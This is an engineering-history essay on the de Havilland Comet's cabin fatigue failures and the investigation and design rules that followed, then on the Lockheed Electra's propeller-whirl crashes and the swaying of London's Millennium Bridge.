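De Havilland learned of the new concern through Robert Harper, its chief structural engineer, who sat on a government committee on military aircraft. In October 1952 the committee drafted a rule for Royal Air Force transport aircraft that kept the static tests and added 10,000 applications of a pressure somewhat above *P*. The Air Registration Board followed on 19 June 1953 with a draft for civil aircraft that raised the number to 15,000.

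The Board also explained in its draft that the test pressure was higher than *P* to allow for scatter, the variation in fatigue life between structures built to the same drawings. It suggested that riveted joints and the frames of doors and windows might need a design pressure of 3*P* to pass. De Havilland had designed the Comet's basic cabin structure to 2½*P*. The draft identified parts of a cabin where the old static rules might not be enough, although the Board had not found a fault in the Comet itself.

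In July 1953, de Havilland re-examined the Comet's cabin. No Comet had then flown more than 2,500 hours, or about 800 pressurised flights. The company reused a front test section that had already been pressurised 2,000 times. By September it had applied the working pressure about 16,000 more times, bringing the total to 18,000.

The test ended when the skin failed by fatigue at the corner of a window. The crack had started at a small defect in the metal. The test had shown how and where a cabin could fail, but the engineers were asking when it would fail. The specimen had survived nearly twice the planned life of the aircraft and more than 20 times the number of flights that any Comet had made, so they concluded that the cabin was safe "with an ample margin".

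Harper knew that the earlier high-pressure tests might have lengthened the specimen's life, as the RAE's director later argued they had. He thought 18,000 pressure cycles were enough to allow for any such effect, both for the aircraft then flying and for the immediate future. The Court called this view reasonable given what was known at the time.

Even apart from that effect, the margin was smaller than it looked. De Havilland had applied roughly the working pressure, while the Board's draft called for a higher one because a single specimen might be stronger than average. According to evidence given in 1954, experience with highly stressed structures suggested that the longest life could be at least nine times the shortest. If the test section was at the strong end, the weakest cabin might have lasted only 2,000 flights. That was still well above what any Comet had flown by July 1953, but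 only a fifth of the target. De Havilland did not think its cabin was highly stressed, so it would not have expected this range to apply. But the test alone was better evidence that the fleet could keep flying for a while than that every cabin would last ten years.

### The crash near Calcutta

A Comet broke up in the air between the first draft rule and the new test. On 2 May 1953, exactly a year after passenger flights began, a BOAC Comet left Calcutta for Delhi in a severe thunderstorm. According to the FAA, the crew lost radio contact six minutes after take-off while climbing to 7,500 feet, and witnesses saw the aircraft come down in flames. All 43 people on board died.

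An Indian court reported on 26 May, just over three weeks later. It concluded that the structure had failed through overstressing, either because of severe gusts or because the pilot had overcontrolled the aircraft or lost control in the storm. It recommended examining the wreckage more closely to find which part had failed first. It also suggested giving pilots a better feel for the air loads on the control surfaces.

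The Court found no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian finding on this Comet, and the height is consistent with that conclusion. Even if the cabin had still held air at sea-level pressure, the difference at 7,500 feet would have been only about 3.6 lb/sq in, less than half of *P*, so pressure alone was much less likely to burst the cabin there than at 27,000 feet. In hindsight, people often suspect that fatigue destroyed this Comet too. The FAA's account includes it among the cabins weakened by fatigue, although it also notes that the official cause has never changed. Fatigue may still have weakened some part of the structure before the storm broke it.

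### Elba and the Abell Committee

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter, left Rome for London at 9.31 GMT. It had flown the world's first jet passenger service. The weather was good. At about 9.51, when the aircraft was probably approaching 27,000 feet, its captain broke off mid-sentence while speaking by radio to another BOAC aircraft. Witnesses on Elba saw wreckage fall into the sea, part of it in flames. All 29 passengers and six crew died.

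Two months earlier, after a repair to a door, BOAC had pressurised Yoke Peter's cabin to 11 lb/sq in, the proof pressure set by the rules, and the cabin had survived. The aircraft flew another 474 hours before the accident. A proof test can show that no crack is yet long enough to burst the cabin at that pressure, but it does not directly measure how soon one will be.

BOAC suspended its Comet passenger services and called a meeting for the next day. The Minister, Alan Lennox-Boyd, supported the decision but did not withdraw the aircraft's certificate. Later that month he told the House of Commons that engineers had examined four of the remaining aircraft in detail and found nothing to explain the crash. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, an MP asked him to correct press speculation that metal fatigue had contributed. Lennox-Boyd replied that nobody should rule out any conclusion.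 He added that he would have to decide about resuming flights long before the public inquiry reported.

The risk of fatigue was public knowledge. *Comets grounded for Examination*, a newsreel script dated 15 January 1954, described to cinema audiences how engineers were stripping each aircraft and testing its parts for signs of fatigue. The engineers had difficulty deciding which parts were likely to have failed.

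That task fell to a committee under Charles Abell, BOAC's deputy operations director for engineering. Its other members came from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board. The members knew the Comet best, but their organisations had operated, designed and approved it. The committee listed six main possibilities.

| Possible cause | What the committee looked at |
|---|---|
| Flutter of the control surfaces | The mechanism joining these surfaces to the hydraulic units that moved them |
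| Failure of the main structure | Abnormally high loads, especially from gusts, on any part that experience had made suspect |
| Flying controls | Faults in the hydraulic units and in the linkages to the pilot's controls |
| Fatigue | Mainly the wing |
| Explosive decompression of the cabin | Damage from loading steps, the repairs to it, and possible defects in the window panels |
| Engine installation | Every cause of fire that the members could imagine |

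The committee had good reason to worry about the wing. At about the time of the Elba accident, cracks had appeared near the wheel wells of a prototype that the RAE was testing, after the equivalent of about 6,700 flying hours. Abell told the Court that wing fatigue had seemed much more likely than cabin fatigue, because the load on a cabin changes far less often. Harper and Ronald Bishop, de Havilland's chief designer, still believed that the 18,000 pressurisations had removed any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life.

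Abell's evidence suggests that the committee compared cabin fatigue with wing fatigue and judged it much less likely, whereas according to the FAA's account nobody considered it at this stage. Adding cabin fatigue to a review checklist would not have helped much, because the committee already had a test result that seemed to rule it out. Someone would have needed to ask whether the test section still represented the cabins in service.

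The committee still considered fire the most likely cause when it finished its work. Part of the wreckage had fallen in flames, and the Comet carried its engines and much of its fuel inside the wings. But pathologists at the University of Pisa, who examined the bodies recovered near Elba, found injuries from explosive decompression and concluded that the burns had come after death. This suggested that the cabin had burst before the fire reached the passengers. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report does not record whether the committee had seen these findings.

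BOAC and de Havilland then made a large number of modifications. One was a shield of strong steel plate around parts of the engines to contain a broken turbine blade, although there was no record of a blade failing in an engine of this type. The committee left the cabin's main structure unchanged, even though a fatigue crack had ended the 1953 test. Cost may have played some part, since a steel shield is easier to add to a finished aircraft than a thicker skin, but the evidence given to the Court suggests that the main reason was confidence in the test.

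### The decision to resume flights

Abell sent his report to BOAC's operations director on 17 February. Two days later BOAC's chairman forwarded it to the Minister. He wrote that once the work was complete and if no new clue had appeared, the airline would have taken every possible step before carrying passengers again.

The Minister told the Commons that he had two expert bodies to advise him, the Air Registration Board and the Air Safety Board (Hansard, 1954). The Air Safety Board was purely advisory and was led by Air Chief Marshal Sir Frederick Bowhill. Lord Brabazon sat on both boards, so they were not fully separate. The Air Safety Board's five members also included Sir Arnold Hall, the director of the RAE, who would soon lead the investigation into the crashes.

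Bowhill gave his board's advice on 5 March. He acknowledged nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba accident. He thought a very severe gust would fully explain the Calcutta crash, but he could not rule out a cause common to both. The board saw no justification for special restrictions, since "everything humanly possible" had been done. It recommended a return to normal service after the modifications and flight tests.

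Brabazon made the same argument in his letter for the Air Registration Board, which the Court quoted in paragraph 55. He admitted that the reason for the accident was still unknown, but wrote that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". His board saw no reason to keep the Comets out of service once the changes were complete and tested. The Court dated the letter 4 April but probably meant 4 March, because flights had resumed by April.

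Both boards admitted that they did not know the cause. They argued that the engineers had dealt with every cause on the list, and so had probably dealt with the actual one too. This holds only if the list was complete and each remedy worked. As Brabazon's phrase implied, the aircraft's safety depended on the imagination of people who had already decided that the cabin was sound.

Lennox-Boyd announced on 8 March that passenger services would resume on the 23rd if the flight tests went well. He congratulated the technical bodies on the speed of their work. The MP John Rankin asked whether the decision implied a criticism, since nobody had grounded the Comets for a similar overhaul after their first serious accident. Lennox-Boyd did not think so. *Comet Flights Resume* (The Press, 1954) reported that a Comet left London for Johannesburg on 23 March with 36 passengers.

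The search off Elba was still going on when flights resumed. The Royal Navy had found its first wreckage on the seabed on 12 February, using underwater television, and the engines reached de Havilland's engine company on 21 March, two days before the flights restarted. The committee's favoured explanation was fire, and the engines were the possible source that worried it most, so a short delay would have let engineers examine the best available evidence on that point. When they did examine the engines, they found that no part had failed before the aircraft broke up and that all the fire damage was external. In March, though, nobody expected the Navy to recover nearly as much of the aircraft as it eventually did.

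The Court blamed nobody for the return to service. In paragraph 31 of its report on the Naples accident, it noted that neither Britain nor other countries routinely grounded a whole type after one unexplained accident. It also accepted that engineers had dealt with everything the experts then considered dangerous, and concluded that the Minister had received proper advice.

This was a fair judgment by the custom of the time, but that custom suits conventional aircraft, which have a long record of similar types behind them, better than novel ones. Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours by April 1954, and two had already broken up in the air. Even with no losses, a record of that length would rule out only a loss rate above about 1 in 8,300 hours, by the 3/*n* rule.

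The custom also depended on counting only one of those two losses as unexplained. The Indian court's finding, which may well have been correct, made this possible. But Bowhill's own board had said it could not exclude a common cause. This was a reason to treat the Elba crash as more than an isolated accident, at least until engineers had examined the wreckage already on its way to them.

### Naples

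On the evening of 8 April, the Comet G-ALYY, known as Yoke Yoke, left Rome for Cairo. South African Airways was operating it under charter from BOAC. At about 6.57 GMT the crew reported that they were level with Naples and climbing to 35,000 feet. The last signal came at 7.05, and the aircraft probably broke up about five minutes later, at or near the top of its climb. All 14 passengers and seven crew died.

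BOAC stopped its Comet flights again that night. The next day, Hansard records, Lennox-Boyd reminded the Commons that he had given his "full concurrence" to the decision to resume services. This time, after consulting both boards, he withdrew the British certificate of airworthiness from every Comet. According to Hansard, the aircraft had fallen into water 520 fathoms (more than 3,000 feet) deep, and salvage was impossible.

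Yoke Yoke had made only 900 pressurised flights, fewer than a tenth of the number de Havilland had planned for. Its cabin had passed a proof test at 11 lb/sq in on 15 February. After Elba, engineers had given it special checks and modified its airframe, controls and fire protection. It still failed at about the same height as Yoke Peter and after about the same time in the air. The modifications made many of the causes on the Abell Committee's list much less likely to explain the second accident.

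## The Comet tank test and what it changed, 1954 onwards

After the Naples accident, the Minister of Supply told Sir Arnold Hall, the director of the RAE, to investigate both crashes with all the establishment's resources. The similarity of the two accidents, and the modifications made between them, led the RAE to reconsider cabin fatigue, which de Havilland thought its 1953 test had ruled out. On 18 April 1954, ten days after the accident, Hall decided to test a complete cabin.

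He regarded this as one of several lines of inquiry. The RAE also flew another Comet unpressurised to look for flutter and control faults. According to a newsreel commentary published by Learning on Screen, the scientist Anne Burns made forty of these flights.

### A Comet in a water tank

The RAE used G-ALYU, known as Yoke Uncle, for the cabin test. The aircraft had flown 3,521 hours for BOAC. The engineers planned to pressurise the cabin repeatedly until it failed. They used water because a cabin filled with compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and almost certainly destroyed the evidence of where the failure began. Water barely compresses, so it stores little energy to release when a crack opens. This meant the engineers could find where the crack started, repair the cabin and continue the test.

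The weight of a cabin full of water would have strained the structure in ways that no flight does. The engineers therefore put the fuselage in a tank and filled the tank and the cabin together, so that the water outside supported the weight of the water inside. The tank held 200,000 gallons, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

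For each simulated flight, pumps raised the cabin pressure to its working value and then let it fall, while hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. Simulating three hours of flying took about five minutes. After roughly every 1,000 flights, the engineers applied a proof test at 11 lb/sq in. They left out vibration and the loads of take-off and landing because nobody knew precisely how large they were. All of these add to fatigue, so a cabin would probably last longer in the tank than in the air.

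Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After the equivalent of another 1,830 in the water tank, 3,060 in all, the skin tore open from the corner of an escape-hatch window near the front of the cabin. According to Aerossurance, this had happened by 24 June, eleven weeks after the Naples accident. The cabin failed during a proof test, but the Court of Inquiry thought a few more ordinary flights would have had much the same result. Algae in the water had stained the crack, which showed that it had been there for several pressurisations before the skin tore open.

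Percy Walker, head of the RAE's structures department, estimated that 3,060 flights in this test were equivalent to about 2,500 in service. De Havilland had planned for 10,000. Yoke Peter, the aircraft lost near Elba, had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and Yoke Yoke, lost near Naples, had made 900.

### The panel from the cabin roof

The tank test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail early from fatigue, but the RAE needed wreckage to find out whether Yoke Peter's cabin had failed that way. Most of the pieces recovered off Elba had lain close together on the seabed. The investigators reasoned that whatever blew out of the cabin first would have fallen farther back towards Rome. In July they moved the search in that direction, where the sea was so deep that only trawling was practicable.

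In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a panel from the top of the cabin. It contained two small windows for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation instrument. The skin had split along the top of the cabin, through the corners of these windows. Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole at the corner of the rear window.

At the opposite corner, the fracture passed through a crack about a fifth of an inch long. Workers had accidentally made the crack while building the aircraft and, as was normal practice, had drilled a small hole at its end to stop it growing. No witness could find signs of fatigue there, so the Court thought the fracture more likely started at the bolt hole. It put more weight on the high stress around both corners. Alfred Murphy, a professor of metallurgy, told the inquiry that several places were ready to fail by fatigue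 and that a rivet or bolt hole would have been enough to start it.

Pieces of the left wing had scratches and paint from the cabin wall. The pattern of the marks made sense only if the wing was still whole when the cabin struck it. The cabin had therefore burst first, while the aircraft was flying more or less normally. Fire broke out only afterwards, which ruled out the cause the Abell Committee had thought most likely.

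Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer with experience of wooden propellers, offered the only rival explanation. De Havilland had glued long stiffeners to the inside of the cabin skin, and Jablonsky argued that the skin cooled much faster than the stiffeners during a climb, shrank, and broke the glue. He suggested a temperature difference of 60 or 70°C, but measurements at cruising height indicated a maximum of about 10°C. Jablonsky replied that these measurements did not settle what happened in a climb, and the Court accepted that this objection had some merit. It nevertheless rejected his theory. The glue in Yoke Uncle was sound after thousands of hours of real flights, and the rear fuselage hitting the sea could explain the broken glue in the wreckage.

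Investigators had almost no wreckage to examine from the Naples crash. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report says only that it was "at least possible" that the same thing had happened there.

### Two estimates of the stress

De Havilland repaired Yoke Uncle, and the RAE put it back in the tank with strain gauges near the corners of its windows. Strain gauges are small sensors that measure how much the metal stretches, which engineers use to calculate the stress. The RAE estimated that at the working pressure the stress at the edge of the skin was 43,000 lb/sq in, about two-thirds of the 65,000 that would break the metal. De Havilland's own figure had been 28,000.

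De Havilland and the RAE disagreed sharply at first. The Court's three expert assessors pointed out that De Havilland's figure was an average for the skin near the corner, while the RAE's was an estimate of the peak at one point on the edge.

The average stress is often a good guide to whether a panel will survive a single heavy load, because overloaded metal at the edge stretches a little and passes some of its load to the metal beside it. De Havilland had therefore used a reasonable figure for judging whether a cabin would burst under a single load, but fatigue life depends on the peak stress.

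De Havilland had two objections to the RAE's figure. First, the gauges could not measure the stress exactly at the edge, so the RAE had to extrapolate from nearby readings. Second, de Havilland's test section had survived 2*P*, although a stress of 43,000 at the working pressure *P* should have meant 86,000 at 2*P*, about 30 per cent more than the metal could bear.

Hall's separate calculations supported the RAE's estimate, though he did not claim they were exact. The assessors concluded that the peak stress was probably over 40,000 lb/sq in. They answered de Havilland's second objection by explaining how the metal stretches, which also helped explain why the 1953 specimen had lasted so long.

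### What the early overloads did to the 1953 specimen

Up to a certain stress, metal is elastic and springs back when the load comes off. Beyond that it stretches permanently. The specification for this type of alloy allowed a permanent stretch of 0.1 per cent at about 45,000 lb/sq in, according to *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962), an RAE report on a later Comet test.

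The Court explained the effect of an overload without giving numbers, but a simplified example can show it with numbers. Suppose the metal at the window edge stretches permanently once the stress there reaches 50,000 lb/sq in, and the stress then stops rising. At 2*P* the stress at the edge is 50,000 lb/sq in instead of the 86,000 that the elastic calculation predicts. The surrounding skin remains elastic because the stress there is much lower.

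When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin shrinks back to its original size, but the metal at the edge is now slightly too long to fit, so the skin compresses it. The stress at the edge falls by the full 86,000, from 50,000 in tension to 36,000 in compression. The next time the cabin reaches its working pressure, the stress there rises by 43,000, as it would in a new cabin, but it starts from −36,000 and so reaches only 7,000.

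In a new cabin, the stress at the same corner would go from 0 to 43,000 on every flight. The stress changes by the same amount in the overloaded cabin, but mostly while the corner is in compression, and cracks grow mainly when tension pulls them open. The true figures would be different because real metal hardens as it stretches, but the overload would still have greatly reduced the tension where cracks were most likely to start.

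De Havilland had taken its test section to 2*P* twice, and to pressures between *P* and 2*P* many times, before beginning the 1953 fatigue test. No aircraft in service had been through such pressures. The highest pressure Yoke Uncle had held was 1⅓*P*, which in this example would lower the later peak only from 43,000 to about 36,000.

The FAA calls the change in the metal cold-working, and considers the reuse of the test section de Havilland's significant misstep. The change strengthened the section, which made the test results less valuable as evidence. Engineers already understood the effect in general terms and sometimes deliberately overloaded parts to make them last longer. Some had suggested doing this to pressure cabins, though the Court thought it could be dangerous.

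An overload can also help after a crack has formed. *An evaluation of the pressure proof test concept for thin sheet 2024-T3* describes experiments on flat aluminium panels with cracks like those in airliner fuselages. The panels lasted longer after a proof test because the overload made the cracks close more tightly and grow more slowly.

The Court called the overloads "at any rate a partial explanation" and accepted that there could be no direct proof. The test section was unrepresentative in other ways too. It was only the front part of a cabin, so de Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff wall, or bulkhead. It lacked some of its windows, and those that mattered were rather close to the bulkhead, which would have changed the stress around them. The assessors could not say whether the bulkhead had made the section stronger or weaker.

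### How much scatter could explain

Even without the overloads, a test of one specimen could not have shown how long every Comet would last. Cabins built to the same drawings differ slightly in metal thickness and in the stress around each rivet and bolt, so some last longer than others. The Air Registration Board's 1953 draft had tried to allow for this scatter. In highly stressed structures, the longest life can be at least nine times the shortest.

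If de Havilland's section was the strongest in such a range, the weakest cabin would last only 2,000 flights. If it was in the middle, with a factor of three on either side, the weakest would last 6,000. The test could not show which was the case.

But scatter alone does not explain the difference between the 1953 test and the accidents. Both lost aircraft had made fewer than 2,000 flights, and the test specimen's 18,000 cycles were twenty times Yoke Yoke's 900 flights. Unless the range was far wider than nine to one, something else must have lengthened the specimen's life.

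The loads in the test may also matter. Atkinson and colleagues tested another Comet fuselage, G-ALYR, which had made 747 pressurised flights. They applied cabin pressure but no wing loads. The first crack appeared after 5,248 pressurisations, including those in service, and was about to spread uncontrollably after 6,042.

| Cabin | Loads | Pressurisations |
|---|---|---|
| Yoke Yoke (Naples) | Service | 900 at loss, cause not proved |
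| Yoke Peter (Elba) | Service | 1,290 at failure |
| Yoke Uncle | Service, then pressure and wing loads in the tank | 3,060 at failure |
| G-ALYR | Service, then pressure alone in the tank | 5,248 at first crack, 6,042 when close to failure |
| De Havilland's front section | Pressure tests, including overloads to 2*P* | 18,000 at failure |

The cabins lasted longer as their loads became less like those of ordinary service. With so few cabins, this could partly be chance. Atkinson and colleagues warned that their data were too meagre for reliable analysis, but concluded that the simplified loads in full-scale tests probably make a structure seem to last longer than it would in service.

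Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, agreed that Yoke Peter's cabin had burst but was not entirely satisfied with the RAE's explanation that fatigue was the cause. He took Yoke Uncle's 3,000 flights as a fair average life for a cabin and thought it improbable that two others would both fail after only about 1,000.

His doubt was reasonable. If Yoke Uncle was in the middle of a nine-to-one range, lives would run from 1,020 to 9,180 flights, and Yoke Yoke would fall outside it. Walker's estimate of 2,500 flights in service would give a range of about 830 to 7,500, which would include both lost aircraft, though close to the bottom.

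Walker replied that the longest of the three lives was only a little over three times the shortest, which was normal for highly stressed structures. He did not need to assume that Yoke Uncle was average, and it may have been stronger than most. The aircraft that crash also tend to be the weakest in a fleet, so comparing them with an average cabin makes early failures look more surprising than they are.

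Tye could not name another cause. He told the Court that if investigators were confident they had eliminated every other possibility, fatigue would become the most probable explanation. The Court adopted this reasoning. Like the argument that had persuaded both boards to let the Comets fly again in March, it depends on a complete list of causes. By the autumn, however, the investigators also had a cabin that had failed in a tank test and a panel with signs of fatigue.

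### The verdict on de Havilland

The Court found no evidence that negligence had caused either accident. It considered that de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice and could not be blamed for relying on static tests or for not making more use of strain gauges.

Fatigue was an old problem. Aerossurance notes that Wilhelm Albert published the first article on it in 1837, and that railway engineers encountered it in the 1840s. But most of the machine parts that engineers designed against fatigue had to survive a very large number of cycles at low stress. Failures after a few thousand cycles at high stress were rare, because almost nobody designed parts with such short lives.

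The verdict seems fair to the people involved, but it does not mean the flaw was impossible to find. Strain gauges existed, and the Court noted that designers could make wider use of existing methods for calculating stress in a pressure cabin. Before the accidents, the RAE had advised on the Comet's wings but knew almost nothing about how de Havilland had designed the cabin. Even so, outside advice might not have been enough. The RAE itself did not measure the stress at Yoke Uncle's windows until the cabin had failed, partly because there were so many places to check.

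De Havilland's low estimate of the stress also affected how it dealt with cracks found during construction. Its inspectors had found three small ones in the plates around Yoke Peter's aerial windows, and its design department had approved drilling holes at the ends of the cracks. The Court judged that this would have been appropriate if the stress had been as low as de Havilland believed, but it was not appropriate at the actual stress.

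### The story of the square windows

In the popular account, the Comets crashed because their passenger windows were square. The FAA blames "relatively squarish windows", and UNC Charlotte's *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes* notes that today's aircraft windows are round or oval.

Aerossurance points out that neither of the failures with a known origin began at a passenger window. Yoke Peter's cabin broke at an aerial window in the roof, and Yoke Uncle's at an escape hatch. Nobody found where Yoke Yoke's failure began. A former junior member of the RAE's structures department, writing in IMechE's *Readers letters*, also remembered a failure starting in the roof, but at an astrodome rather than an aerial window.

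The passenger windows were rectangles 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches.

The passenger windows were not safe, and on another Comet one of them might well have failed first. De Havilland's 1953 specimen failed at a window corner, and Yoke Uncle already had fatigue cracks at several passenger windows when its escape hatch gave way. In G-ALYR, cracks formed at nine passenger windows and two escape hatches, but none appeared at the aerial windows in more than 11,000 pressurisations. The highest estimated stress was also at a passenger window, 47,700 lb/sq in compared with 34,400 at an aerial window.

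Rounder windows would not have solved the whole problem. All the fatigue cracks in G-ALYR started at rivet holes near the corners, although the stress there was only about half that at the window's edge. Atkinson and colleagues thought that a sharp-edged hole might roughly triple the local stress. The rivets held a frame meant to strengthen the skin around the window, so the reinforcement had created new places for cracks to start.

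Later tests on the Comet 2 support this explanation. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a fuselage with rounded windows that also cracked at its rivet holes. De Havilland planned to redesign the windows, but also to use thicker metal around the cabin, which would lower the stress everywhere.

### Testing whole aircraft

In November 1954, while the inquiry was still sitting, the Air Registration Board announced through the Attorney-General's counsel that complete pressure cabins would have to undergo tank tests like the one at Farnborough. Manufacturers would have to provide at least two airframes of each prototype, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, a British rule of 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not previously been used for strength tests. The rule addressed both main weaknesses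 of the 1953 test.

Walker wrote in *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* (1956) that the Comet tests indicated that the fatigue life of pressure cabins could be more critical than generally supposed. De Havilland published its findings and discussed them with other organisations, including some overseas. Its redesigned Comet 4 began carrying passengers across the Atlantic on 4 October 1958, and the Boeing 707 followed later that month.

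More than forty years after the Comet accidents, *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (Withey, 1997) re-examined them. In a later talk, Withey used modern analysis to propose a likely chain of events.

### From safe life to damage tolerance

De Havilland had designed the Comet for a safe life, meaning that engineers estimate how long a part will last and repair or replace it before it is likely to fail. This estimate is uncertain because even identical parts last for different lengths of time. If the longest life is nine times the shortest and engineers have tested only one specimen, the cautious choice is to assume that it was the strongest and allow only a ninth of its life in service. Testing more specimens would narrow the uncertainty, but few manufacturers can afford to destroy many complete cabins.

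Fail-safe design gives the load another path if one part fails, and places barriers where a crack will stop or turn, so it depends less on predicting when a part will break. The FAA writes that Boeing and other manufacturers of the period used this approach for jets such as the 707. According to Wanhill, Molent and Barter's (2015) history of aircraft structural integrity, the Comet case made engineers generally aware that aircraft have a finite fatigue life and that fail-safe design matters.

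Parts of the Comet already slowed cracks somewhat. In the middle of G-ALYR's cabin, rivets joined the skin to the frames that ran around the fuselage. A crack slowed as it crossed one of these frames, and if it ran into a rivet hole it stopped for a while, once for more than 1,800 pressurisations. Frames bolted to the skin in the usual way had no effect on cracks. The riveted frames worked a little like the crack arrestors on welded ships, but they only delayed failure.

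A fail-safe structure is protected against a second failure only if someone finds the first. In 1977 fatigue caused a Boeing 707 to lose its right tailplane on landing, and in 1988 Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, lost part of its cabin roof in flight.

Current American rules require damage tolerance, which combines fail-safe design with planned inspection. The aircraft must be able to fly safely with specified damage until the next inspection. Engineers need to know how small a crack inspectors can reliably find, how large a crack the structure can withstand, and how many flights a crack takes to grow from one size to the other. They do not have to predict exactly what will start the crack, so the method gives some protection against unforeseen causes, provided that inspectors look in the right place.

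The G-ALYR results show how hard it would have been to protect the original Comet by inspection. The first crack in G-ALYR was 0.2 inches long when engineers found it. After another 794 pressurisations it was more than 6 inches long and about to spread rapidly. To give inspectors two chances to find it, an airline would have had to check that window corner about every 400 flights. But a crack in Yoke Uncle, which was tested with wing loads as well, had grown two to six times as fast, which would have reduced the interval to roughly 65 to 200 flights. The RAE's engineers had also found their cracks on bare metal, after removing the paint from corners where they expected cracks.

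## Later designs whose flaws appeared in service

After Tacoma, the welded ships and the Comet, engineers introduced wind tunnel tests for bridge decks, tougher ship steel and fatigue tests of complete cabins. These measures worked fairly well against the kinds of failure that had prompted them but protected less well against others. An airliner, a footbridge, an aircraft battery, a container ship and a yacht have since passed review, then failed in ways their reviewers had not properly examined.

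### The Lockheed Electra, 1959 and 1960

The Electra was an American airliner with four turboprops, jet engines that drive propellers. Each engine produced about 5,000 horsepower and turned a propeller with larger, wider blades than those on earlier airliners. On 29 September 1959 an Electra lost its left wing over Texas, and all 34 people on board died. Less than six months later another lost its right wing over Indiana. The second crash killed 63 people, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's official accident report, *Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US, Near Cannelton, Indiana, March 17, 1960* (1961).

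Investigators traced both crashes to propeller whirl. A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope, so if something tilts it upwards, it also swings to one side. An engine on a flexible mount can therefore wobble so that its propeller hub traces a small circle. Air striking the tilted propeller can push the hub further around the circle.

In a simplified model, the air's turning force is *q* times the tilt, and the damping force is *c* times the speed at which the tilt changes. If the tilt is *A* and the hub circles at a rate ω, the air adds energy at a rate of *q*ω*A*² and damping removes it at a rate of *c*ω²*A*². The wobble grows when

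*q* > *c*ω

Flying faster increases *q*, roughly with the square of the airspeed. A stiff mount makes ω large, so damping normally suppresses the wobble. If part of the mount breaks, ω falls, and the wobble can grow at a speed that used to be safe. On the Electra, the frequency of the slower wobble also came close to a natural frequency of the wing, which made the wing flutter.

With sound mounts the engines were stable, and Lockheed had certified the aircraft on that basis. But hard landings, which were common in the Electra's early days, could break a mount. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra*, a lessons-learned account, explains that pilots of older airliners were used to cutting the power well above the runway and gliding down. On the Electra, this made the big propellers act as brakes. It also removed the lift they had added by blowing fast air over the wings, so the aircraft dropped.

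Five mounts held each engine. If the upper one broke, the other four kept the engine in place with no visible droop, so a mechanic walking round the aircraft would not notice. This was good fail-safe design by the usual standard, but the break made the engine's support less stiff, and the flutter rules did not yet require manufacturers to check an aircraft in that state.

Experience with older aircraft also misled the engineers who tested the propellers. They measured vibration stresses only on the inboard pair, which they expected to be critical. When Lockheed later fitted another make of propeller, engineers also measured an outboard one and found higher stresses there, above the acceptable level.

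It is less certain that hard landings had damaged both aircraft. Some passengers said the second Electra's landing at Chicago, just before its last flight, was very hard. The Civil Aeronautics Board treated damage from that landing as a possible contributing factor, along with severe turbulence. According to the FAA account, broken mounts were a major cause of both accidents. The Board's wording seems safer, but the design was at fault either way, because later tests showed the danger of a weakened mount.

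The FAA kept the Electras flying while engineers looked for the cause. Three days after the second crash, it cut their maximum cruising speed from 324 knots to 275. The first aircraft's flight engineer had logged a speed no higher than that nine minutes before its wing broke. Five days later the FAA lowered the limit to 225 knots, which by the square rule roughly halved *q* from its value at 324 knots. The Comets had also flown passengers before anyone knew the cause of the Elba crash, but the Electras had a speed restriction that would help against almost any kind of flutter.

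Lockheed then re-examined the whole design with help from NASA, Boeing and Douglas. The engineers found that the outboard engine housings responded to turbulence differently than the designers had assumed, and that the designers had left out some of the loads on the ribs inside the wing. They tested a powered one-eighth-scale model in a NASA wind tunnel. When they made its outboard mounts less stiff, the propellers began to whirl and the motion spread to the wing.

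Aircraft engineers could have known about this mechanism, because E. S. Taylor and K. A. Browne had described propeller whirl in theory in 1938, in a paper on isolating aircraft from engine vibration. The idea had little influence on design, perhaps because engines and propellers were much smaller then. Unlike the bridge engineers at Tacoma, Lockheed's engineers would not have had to look outside their own industry to learn of it.

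Lockheed redesigned the mounts and engine housings and strengthened the wing, and no Electra has since crashed because of propeller whirl. In 1964 the FAA changed its flutter rule to require manufacturers to consider the forces from a tilting propeller, and to show that an aircraft would stay free of flutter after an engine mount or certain other parts had failed.

### The London Millennium Bridge, 2000

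The Millennium Bridge is a footbridge over the Thames, designed by the engineering firm Arup with the architects Foster and Partners and a sculptor. It opened in June 2000. About 80,000 people crossed it on the first day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The bridge swayed so much from side to side that it closed two days later. Arup reported movements of up to 7 centimetres, at 0.95 cycles per second, according to the trade magazine ENR.

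People take about two steps a second, pushing the ground slightly to one side with the left foot and to the other with the right. The sideways push therefore repeats about once a second, close to the rate at which the bridge swayed. This has no effect on firm pavement, but on a moving deck people adjust their steps to keep their balance. Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* describes how these adjustments increased the sway, which made people adjust even more.

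This is negative damping, as at Tacoma, with walkers supplying the energy instead of the wind. Suppose that each walker pushes the deck in the direction it is already moving, with a force *k* times its sideways speed. For one span, let *M* be the effective mass that sways, *f* the frequency, and ζ the damping as a fraction of the critical amount, which would just prevent oscillation. The structure resists with a force of 4π*f*ζ*M* times the sideways speed. Walkers near the ends of the span feel little movement, so *N* people spread evenly along it add only *Nk*/2. The two are equal when

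*N* = 8π*f*ζ*M*/*k*

Any sway dies away until the crowd exceeds this number, and then it grows. A crowd just below the critical number may therefore notice almost nothing, but a few more people can set the bridge swinging.

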